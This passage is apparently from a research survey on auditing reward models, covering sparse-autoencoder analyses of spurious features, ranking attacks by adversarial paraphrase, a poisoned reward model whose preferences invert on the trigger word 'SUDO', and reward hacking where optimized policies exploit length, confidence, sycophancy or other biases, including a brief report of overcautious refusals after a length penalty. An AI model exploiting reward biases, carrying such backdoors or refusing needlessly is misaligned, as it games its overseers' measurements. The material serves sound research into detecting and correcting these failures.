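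CIRM's direct effects were small. On pairs where the preferred response was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. A simple per-character penalty raised it to 85.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the preferred response was longer. CIRM avoided that drop, mainly because it changed so little.

The researchers also used the edited reward models to label preference pairs and trained Llama 3 on the labels. Llama 3's length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5 to 41.9 percent with GRM and from 37.8 to 39.5 percent with FsfairX. The edit made GRM choose the longer response slightly less often, in 51.7 percent of pairs instead of 54.9. FsfairX chose it as often as before, in about 63 percent of pairs, so a weaker preference for length can't explain the improvement with FsfairX.

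CIRM selects neurons by how closely they track a feature, which tests whether they encode it but not whether they affect the reward. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, and later layers may be able to recover a response's length from the many neurons that CIRM does not change.

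## Sparse autoencoders applied to reward models

An auditor builds a linear probe for a feature they already suspect the reward model favors, such as bold text. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of features from the embeddings alone. The auditor then looks for the ones that affect the reward and tries to work out what each one detects.

### Splitting an embedding into features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an embedding h into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from that list:

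z = TopK( E(h − b) )

ĥ = Dz + b

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

E and D are learned matrices and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss L, so that the remaining activations preserve as much of the embedding as possible. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty λ · Σ|zᵢ|, which pushes most activations to zero. Training either version requires no preference labels.

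Each column of D is the direction fᵢ of one feature. There are usually many more features than numbers in the embedding, so several combinations of features could produce the same embedding, and the sparsity requirement favors the one with the fewest features. Suppose a two-number embedding has three feature directions: (1, 0) for accuracy, (0, 1) for headings and (0.6, 0.8) for padding. The embedding (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 units of accuracy plus 1.6 of headings, or 2 units of padding alone. With k = 1, the autoencoder uses the padding feature and reconstructs the embedding exactly.

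If a linear head reads the same embedding, the score splits into parts:

w · h = w · b + Σ zᵢ (w · fᵢ) + w · (h − ĥ)

The first part is constant, each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score, and the last part comes from whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With w = (1, 0.5), the padding feature contributes 2 × 1 = 2 points, which is the whole score. Most studies put the autoencoder at an earlier layer, where no such formula holds, so researchers have to change a feature's activation and run the rest of the reward model to see how the score changes.

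Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the sum exact by building the reward model around it. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million sequences of ordinary web text. They then discarded the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the layers below it and a linear head on 80,000 preference pairs. In the resulting model, SARM, the score is simply

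r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

The eight-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response. An auditor can see how much each feature contributes to a score, and changing wᵢ affects only the responses in which feature i is active. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of some safety features, rewards shifted substantially on the targeted dataset and barely changed on the other dataset. *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, also builds a lightweight preference model from sparse features.

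With SARM, an auditor can tell from a feature's weight whether the reward model relies on it, since a feature with zero weight has no effect. The auditor still has to find out what the feature detects.

### Ranking features by preference

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, rank them by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers. They add up feature i's activations over all the preferred responses to get A⁺, do the same for the rejected ones to get A⁻, and compute

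sᵢ = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all features. It keeps rare features from dominating the ranking. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02.

A high score means that a feature correlates with preference in the data, but spurious features do too. Length can also affect the score, because the totals add up activations at the ends of sentences. If preferred responses have more sentences, even irrelevant features will tend to score above zero.

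Shi and colleagues trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' internal states. GPT-4o rated each top-ranked feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, based on the text that most activated it. They kept the 32 features with the highest rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 80 percent of the time and never differed by more than two points.

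To test the selection, they used the 32 features to find the preference pairs that most clearly reward safe behavior, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after flipping 5 percent of the labels.

| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety, 1B (%) | Chat, 1B (%) | Safety, 3B (%) | Chat, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
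| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAFER's features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Safety accuracy fell by about 20 points without any loss in chat accuracy, so the features identified the safety pairs very precisely. Removing the lowest-scoring 4 percent of pairs instead raised safety accuracy to 94.2 percent for the smaller model and 96.5 percent for the larger one.

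These experiments change the training data rather than the features inside a reward model, so they don't show that the original model relied on the 32 features. A simple text classifier trained to recognize refusals might also have found the right pairs, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one. GPT-4o's filter also discards features that separate preferred from rejected responses for reasons unrelated to safety, which an auditor looking for spurious features would want to examine first.

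An earlier forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by their effect on the reward of an open preference model and used those features to write a "jailbreak" response by hand.

### Deleting features and rescoring

To test whether the reward relies on a feature, researchers can set the feature's activation to zero, decode the result, and run the rest of the reward model on it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for Markdown formatting in *SteerRM*. They used 500 answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in Markdown, along with its plain version of each in the same words. They ranked features by the average rise in activation under Markdown, divided by how much that rise varied. A feature that rises by 1 in every pair therefore ranks above one that rises by 2 in half the pairs and not at all in the others. They then set the top ten features to zero in six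 reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The test was RM-Bench, whose comparisons are easy when the correct answer has the more attractive format, normal when both answers have the same format, and hard when the wrong answer has the more attractive format.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
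| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points on average and accuracy on easy ones fell by 5.1, as expected if the deleted features had been adding reward for format. The average gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from 42 to 30 points, but a model that ignored style would have no such gap. The remaining gap may come from Markdown signals outside the ten features or from other differences in style.

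Sun and colleagues argue that this kind of edit requires sparse features, because a simpler method failed badly. That method subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain states from every response's state. With Skywork-Reward, accuracy dropped to 20.8 percent on easy comparisons and rose to 81.5 percent on hard ones, so the model now strongly favored the plainer answer. But subtracting the same vector from both answers leaves the difference between their states unchanged at that layer, so any effect on the ranking depends on how later layers process the shift. Null-space projection would have been a fairer comparison, because it removes a different amount from each response.

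The same procedure worked on a controlled test of politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, a difference of nine of the 200 test pairs. Deleting politeness features raised it to 66.0 percent. In both tests the researchers named the property before they began, so they gave up the sparse autoencoder's main advantage over a probe.

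In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) look for features without naming them. They study process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In one example, a model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They collected wrong steps with high scores, compared them with all other steps, and selected the features whose average activation differed most according to a t-test.

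They don't simply delete these features. They score each step as if the feature had each of its usual values, then average the results:

R̂(x) = Σ P(Z = z) · R(x with the feature set to z)

Suppose a stock phrase activates a feature in half of all steps, and a step scores 0.97 with the feature on and 0.57 with it off. Its adjusted score is the average of the two, 0.77, whether or not it contains the phrase. Using adjusted scores to choose among candidate steps raised final-answer accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on grade-school problems. These accuracies are averages over two reward models and three language models.

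The comparison used to select features is a weak point. Every step in the suspect group is wrong and highly scored, while the other group mixes correct steps with wrong steps that got low scores. The t-test can therefore select a feature that detects errors, or one that tends to be active when scores are high. Averaging over an error-detecting feature would remove useful information. Comparing wrong and correct steps with equally high scores would at least rule out features that only track the score.

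Song and colleagues found that changing the selected features lowered the scores of suspect steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps, while changing random features had almost no effect. Random features in a sparse autoencoder are mostly inactive, so a stronger control would use features that are active as often as the selected ones.

### Sparse features compared with raw embeddings

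*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether sparse features reveal more than the raw states from which they come. The paper starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and changes them until the ranking flips, using three methods:

- GPT-4o rewrites the five words or word fragments in each response that most affect the reward, for up to 15 rounds
- the better response gets a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a statement that it is helpful and safe
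- the word "SUDO" goes into the prompt, which inverts the preferences of a model that someone has deliberately trained on poisoned data

With a Skywork model built on Llama 8B, paraphrasing flipped 41 percent of the correctly ranked pairs from Helpful-Harmless, and the added statements flipped 36 percent. The paraphrasing method searches for a failure, so the 41 percent figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip a ranking.

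The researchers then trained a small neural network to tell original pairs from flipped ones. Its input was the difference between the two responses in either the raw states of a middle layer or the sparse features of that layer.

| Reward model | Paraphrase, raw (%) | Paraphrase, sparse (%) | Added statements, raw (%) | Added statements, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 50.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 | 93.9 |
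| Skywork-Qwen 4B | 56.1 | 94.9 | 77.5 | 94.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 54.1 | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Poisoned 7B | 51.4 | 92.7 | 73.6 | 98.2 |

This gap is surprising, since the encoder computes the sparse features from the raw states and can't add information. Part of the gap may arise because the sparse method encodes each token separately before averaging over the response, while the raw version averages the states directly, which can hide a change to a few words. The paper's other baselines, a linear probe and a classifier on principal components, also average without a nonlinear step for each token, so comparing against them doesn't show whether sparsity itself is responsible.

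The detector also learned to pick up on which model wrote the text. GPT-4o had written every paraphrase, and accuracy with sparse features fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent when Claude wrote them instead. With newly worded statements, it fell from 93.9 to 83.1 percent. Both lower figures are still well above the raw version's. A better test would include GPT-4o paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged, because a detector of instability should distinguish those from paraphrases that flipped it.

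Detecting a change turned out to be a different problem from correcting its effect. The researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activation rose most in the changed responses. As a control, they suppressed 200 random features instead. The table shows the results for the poisoned model.

| Change to the pair | Rankings restored, selected features (%) | Rankings restored, random features (%) | Original pairs still correct, selected (%) | Original pairs still correct, random (%) |
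|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4 | 34.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Added statements | 50.4 | 27.0 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

The selected features clearly caused the error for the trigger word. For paraphrases, suppressing the selected features did no better than suppressing random ones, although the detector was over 90 percent accurate. The sparse features encode the difference between original and paraphrased text, but this experiment doesn't show that the top 200 changed the reward.

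### Assigning dimensions to named attributes

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may not learn separate features for length and confidence. BiasReducer, the head-editing method described earlier, reserves one dimension for each attribute on a list. Its autoencoder takes as input the difference between two responses' embeddings, Δh = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ belongs to the preferred response. Each reserved dimension is trained to track natural differences between responses in its attribute, such as the difference in word count. Controlled rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response determine which direction means "longer." Another training term captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that traces of rewriting don't end up in the length dimension.

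Liu and colleagues compared this with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same pairs. The ordinary autoencoder's best-matching feature for each attribute had an average correlation of 0.26 with that attribute on new data, compared with 0.55 for the assigned dimensions. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to only about 30 percent of the variance, so a dimension labeled "confidence" also responds to other things.

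BiasReducer uses the dimension only to detect the attribute. It edits the reward head as in null-space projection with an adjustable strength λ, but along the direction C_a = Cov(h, z_a), where z_a is the dimension's activation. For each attribute, it chooses the λ that gives the largest edit without exceeding a set loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it picks the attributes that the reward varies with most and whose edits change the scores most. This step uses no preference labels and, like the naive comparison, can't separate length from quality, so the list it picks from has to contain only true biases.

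Editing for several attributes raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three bias benchmarks, averaged over five reward models. Further training with RRM's method raised it by 4 to 5 points on each. Liu and colleagues also trained two language models using an edited reward model. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 under the unedited reward, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated them slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29). Llama 3.2 3B also wrote shorter answers, with no change in rated quality.

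### When the label is wrong

Most other sparse features get their names after training, usually from a language model that reads the texts activating them. The name is a guess about what those texts have in common, and texts from preference data often share several properties.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tested one such guess, that features more active when the reward is high detect good reasoning. They ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal states. The rewards came from reinforcement learning, and the study examined a language model rather than a reward model's own embedding, but an auditor of a reward model would make the same inference.

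The selected features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features together. This score is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. A high score was partly guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the features for separating these same examples.

Simpler features also distinguished high-reward attempts from low-reward ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward attempts and 69 percent of the low-reward ones, and the reasoning section was closed in 100 percent and 83 percent, respectively. A classifier given only an attempt's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it contained a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. One given only words and short phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text. Much of what looked like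 good reasoning was therefore the presence of a finished answer. Comparing finished correct answers with finished wrong ones would remove this confound.

A reward model may be right to penalize an attempt that stops halfway, but it is a mistake to label a feature "good reasoning" when it tracks whether an answer is finished. That label would reassure an auditor who sees a large weight on the feature, while a model trained against the reward might learn to add a confident final answer to poor work.

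Features that other researchers published as examples have similar problems. GPT-4o described one SARM feature with positive weight as calculations and programming, but two of the three excerpts printed for it end in a boxed answer, the format that reWordBench showed some reward models rely on. SAFER's highest-ranked feature, with a score of 0.59, was labeled as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet a positive score means that the feature is more active in the preferred, safer responses, so it may detect discussion of harmful topics, including refusals that name the harm, rather than promotion of it.

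In SteerRM, one feature that responded reliably to Markdown had an automatic label about data structures and Python functions, and another had a label about software installation. Both activated most strongly on asterisks, underscores and heading marks, which are common in technical text. A search of the labels for "formatting" would have missed both features. Sun and colleagues found them by comparing versions of an answer that differed only in Markdown. SARM's feature could be checked the same way, by removing the box from a solution, leaving the calculation unchanged, and seeing whether the activation falls.

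Labels also affect conclusions about whole training methods. *Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla, 2026) studied reward models with an information bottleneck, the kind of compression InfoRM uses. Liu and Shukla trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors just before and just after the bottleneck, at several strengths of compression. Features classed as spurious disappeared completely, but safety-related features also weakened. Ordinary reward models had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best compressed one.

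This complicates the result from the planted-prefix test, where compression gave most of the protection. Compression can remove a shortcut and still lose more accuracy elsewhere than it gains from the removal. The complete disappearance of spurious features also may not mean that the compressed vectors no longer contain them. An autoencoder trained on those vectors learns its own set of features, so a property without a separate feature may still be present as part of another.

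### Reconstruction error and borrowed autoencoders

An autoencoder's reconstruction loss weights errors in every direction equally, but a linear head's output changes only with error along its weight vector. Suppose an embedding has length 10 and the reconstruction misses it by 0.5, so the squared error is only 0.25 percent of the embedding's squared length. If the head's weight vector has length 4 and the error lies along it, the reward changes by 2 points, enough to reverse many rankings.

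Sun and colleagues therefore measured the reward as well. They used autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and replaced a reward model's states with their reconstructions, without deleting any features. In the first ten layers, this alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The errors were much larger in later layers, so SteerRM works only in the first ten. Its main results don't include a version that reconstructs the states but keeps every feature, so they don't separate the effect of deletion from that of reconstruction.

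In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, suppressing 200 features lowered the Skywork-Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 percent to between 57.9 and 59.8 percent. The drop was nearly the same for four different selections of features, which suggests that the autoencoder's reconstruction was the common cause. The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on Helpful-Harmless conversations, while RewardBench 2 also covers mathematics and precise instructions. Reconstruction probably also explains why suppressing random features broke about 13 percent of the original rankings in the paraphrase test and "restored" 35 percent of the flipped ones.

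Another method leaves the states unchanged and uses the features only to compute a correction that is added to the reward. With this method, the Skywork-Qwen model stayed between 82.6 and 84.3 percent on RewardBench 2. The correction restored 95 percent of the Helpful-Harmless rankings flipped by added statements but only 33 percent of those flipped by paraphrases. Because the correction comes from a small model trained on changed pairs, its success doesn't identify which features the original reward relied on.

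Autoencoders for popular base models are free to download, so they are easy to try on reward models built from the same base. Sun and colleagues attribute the large errors in later layers to reward training, which would change the activations the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. But they report that the reconstruction errors closely match those on the base model, which suggests that reward training isn't the main cause. They didn't search beyond layer 9, so their finding that format features sit mostly in layers 1 to 3 doesn't account for later layers.

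Features can mean the same thing in two reward models and still affect their scores differently. Sun and colleagues found ten features in Skywork-Reward and deleted the same ten from the Tulu 3 reward model. Accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent on easy ones, and the overall average fell by 6.5 points. Tulu 3 was now more accurate when the wrong answer had the more attractive format than when the right answer did, so deleting the features chosen for Skywork-Reward had overcorrected.

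Training a sparse autoencoder on the data of interest can help, as SAFER shows. Without the second stage of training on preference data, flipping the labels of the 0.5 percent of pairs selected using the autoencoder's features lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy only from 92.3 to 91.1 percent. With that stage, accuracy fell to 83.1 percent. But Nagilla and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on their selected reasoning attempts, produced a separation that was absent from a general autoencoder for the same layers of Llama, which had a silhouette score of 0.01. They interpret this as a sign that their autoencoder had fitted the peculiarities of a small dataset.

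A borrowed autoencoder has features for Markdown because Markdown is common in web text. It may have none for a distinction that a model learns only from preference data, such as whether a response agrees with a user's mistaken claim. That distinction would then be part of the reconstruction error, which has no features to label. When the autoencoder reconstructs the embedding h that is the input to a linear head with weights w, an auditor can check for this by scoring a counterfactual pair and splitting the change in reward into the part due to features and the part due to the reconstruction error, w · (h − ĥ), where ĥ is the reconstruction. If most of the change is due to the error, the list of features doesn't explain the bias.

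## Why a clean audit can fail once a policy is optimized

An auditor who finds that a reward model favors length can correct the bias, rescore a benchmark and see the preference disappear. But the benchmark's responses were collected beforehand, and a language model trained against the corrected reward will write different ones that the audit didn't test. Tien and colleagues trained robots with reward models that ranked over 90 percent of test pairs correctly, and the robots still failed. Image generators trained against HPS began to produce oversaturated colors.

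Lamparth and colleagues' main concern is reward bias substitution, in which developers correct one bias before training and the trained model exploits another feature instead.

### How training shifts the responses

Training usually starts from an existing language model, called the reference policy π_ref, and limits how far the new policy π can move away from it. The objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

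where r is the learned reward, the KL divergence measures the distance between the two policies, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of padded answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 5 points above all the others. The optimized policy writes it 13 percent of the time with β = 1 and 96 percent of the time with β = 0.5. An audit of 1,000 responses from the reference policy would contain about one such answer on average, and more than a third of such audits would contain none.

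Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it would also raise the share of padded answers from 13 to 96 percent. But accuracy on preference pairs would stay the same, because the rankings don't change. A bias correction can also change the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after the correction.

### Correcting one feature

If φ is now the list of measured features, such as length and confidence, the linear-reliance coefficients on the audit distribution are

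g = E[ φφᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ φ r ]

A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that shrinks one of these coefficients. The standard version subtracts the fitted contribution of feature i:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

If the fitted coefficients are 0.5 for length and 0.3 for confidence, subtracting 0.5 times length from the reward and refitting on the same data gives exactly 0 and 0.3. The corrected reward therefore passes a test for length on the audit distribution, however it behaves on other data. Similarly, full projection guarantees a zero on the examples that produced the probe.

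The correction also depends on which responses the auditor used. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the learned reward contains a feature, which we can take to be length, and its square. When the average length in the audit set is 0 on a standardized scale, the coefficient on length is 1.0, so the developer subtracts length from the reward. When the average is −1.5, the squared term falls as very short responses get longer, so the coefficient is −1.4 and the developer adds length instead. With the same reference policy in both cases, the first correction lowers the optimized policy's true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

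They classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They measure how average true reward and the average of every other spurious feature change between the two policies.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
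| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit. They prove it by constructing four situations with identical audits but different outcomes.

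Each response in the construction has three features, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so each has a coefficient of 1, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality.

The four situations differ only in the reference policy. In its responses, each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but length may be correlated with the other two features. Optimizing a reward that includes length also shifts any feature correlated with length. Removing length from the reward undoes that shift, so each feature's average changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The results below use β = 1.

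| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in all four cases, so checking that the trained policy writes shorter answers wouldn't distinguish them either. The audit set, both rewards and the true reward are the same in all four, so any accuracy, win rate, correlation or EPIC distance computed from them is also the same. Adding more test pairs or more kinds of pair to the benchmark doesn't change this.

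Confidence falls in the two rows where it changes, so those policies don't exploit it more than before. The fall still counts as substitution, because the definition includes a change in another spurious feature in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the proof would still hold.

The theorem applies best to public leaderboards, which score a reward model once for use with any policy. But a developer who knows β and has audit responses sampled from the reference policy can estimate what the optimized policy will do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces, as in the padded-answer example.

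Benchmark scores can still be useful predictors of policy quality despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the resulting policy of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

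### A length penalty that raised confidence

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, so a length penalty is a natural correction to test. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts against the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran four random seeds for each of three values of λ, with 600 training steps per run.

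They then tested the policies on questions outside the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, each policy had to answer and state the probability that its answer was right. A Claude model graded the answers. The policies also answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
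| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty (λ = 8) shortened responses by a sixth. It also made the policy slightly more confident, much less accurate on TriviaQA, and worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. All of these changes were statistically significant, but the effects on accuracy and confidence were less clear at λ = 4. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why they changed. The penalty had no consistent effect on sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it.

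Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging uses tokens and reward models tend to score it lower, so training a policy with a length penalty discourages it in two ways. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that five reward models, including this one, usually scored the direct version of an answer higher, even when it was wrong.

The results don't show that this is what happened. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and nothing in the design links the two. A penalty that just damaged the policy's answers could have produced both changes. The researchers didn't directly test whether, at equal length, the reward depends more on stated confidence for the trained policy's responses than for the original ones. They also didn't measure whether the penalized policies refused more questions. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from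 0.29 to 0.52.

There was also little length bias to correct in this experiment. Without a penalty, responses grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, perhaps because training capped them at 256. The strongest penalty pushed length well below its starting point. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which GRPO lengthened Qwen3 8B's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward held the average at 1,178 tokens while the score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A penalty may do less harm where training has added that much padding, but we couldn't distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success using only length and a chat score.

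Two other studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite make substitution more plausible. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model and tested 17 suspected biases. For ten of them, the reward model favored the feature and a strong language model disliked it. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, so a policy had other biases to exploit. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models. Response quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. They showed the refusals through examples and did not measure refusals in a policy trained without the penalty.

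### A length correction on five reward models

The length correction mentioned earlier fits a smooth curve of reward against length over the whole collection, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. It worked across all prompts together but not within each one. Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected rewards to choose the best of 64 responses. The table gives the correlation on general instructions, the length-corrected win rate against responses chosen with the original reward, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

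| Reward model | Correlation within a prompt | Win rate (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

On general instructions, all three Skywork models scored longer responses slightly higher before the correction and slightly lower after it. On mathematics, all five models scored longer solutions higher after the correction, and four of them depended on length more than before.

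Differences between prompts could explain the reversal. Suppose some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. The curve over all prompts will then slope upward, even if length has no effect on how the model ranks answers to any one prompt. Subtracting the curve will penalize the longer answers to every prompt. If harder mathematics problems get longer solutions and lower scores, the curve will slope downward, and subtracting it will reward length.

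The win rates are all within two percentage points of 50%, so the effects on general instructions were small. The theorem isn't needed to explain these failures, because an auditor could have found the problem by computing the correlation within each prompt on the same fixed responses. The experiment didn't track other spurious features, so the two significant losses, for AllenAI and Skywork-Qwen 8B, could come from either overcorrection or substitution.

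### Length and sycophancy

Correcting for length is more likely to affect another feature if that feature is correlated with length in the responses language models write. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had decided the writer was at fault. Another language model had judged whether each response endorsed the writer's behavior.

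Responses that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95 percent interval, 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the prompt and the model. This may be because explaining why someone was wrong takes longer than agreeing with them. A length penalty could therefore favor agreement unintentionally. However, the researchers found no reliable link between length and each model's separate one-word verdict on the writer.

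A length penalty might instead reduce sycophancy, because in work by Beigi and colleagues, a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also increased the other. The correlation in the Reddit data is observational, and sycophancy did not clearly change in the length-penalty experiment. These findings are a reason to measure sycophancy after correcting for length, but they don't show whether it will rise or fall.

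### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, including papers on several methods described earlier. None reported enough to show that it had successfully reduced bias by Lamparth and colleagues' standard.

In five of the papers, true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the researchers' own retests of two methods. In one, Fein and colleagues' projection made AllenAI's choices worse. In another, Bu and colleagues tested balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. GPT-4o favored the resulting policy in 25 percent of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 45 percent. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning, so the correction probably went too far.

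Twelve papers, including those on RRM, Crome and Causal Reward Adjustment, reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13, including Papadatos and Freedman's paper on a sycophancy penalty, didn't isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's true reward.

This standard is demanding, and failing to meet it is not evidence that substitution occurred. Whether a study meets it also depends on sample size. By default, a change in another feature counts if it is larger than statistical noise, so a study with enough responses could label a trivial change in confidence as contamination. The researchers mention an alternative threshold based on the size of the change, which seems better for deciding whether a change matters.

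### Testing the trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can remedy this failure by generating responses from both optimized policies, the one trained on the original reward and the one trained on the corrected reward. The auditor then compares the two policies' average true reward and their averages for every listed spurious feature. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes.

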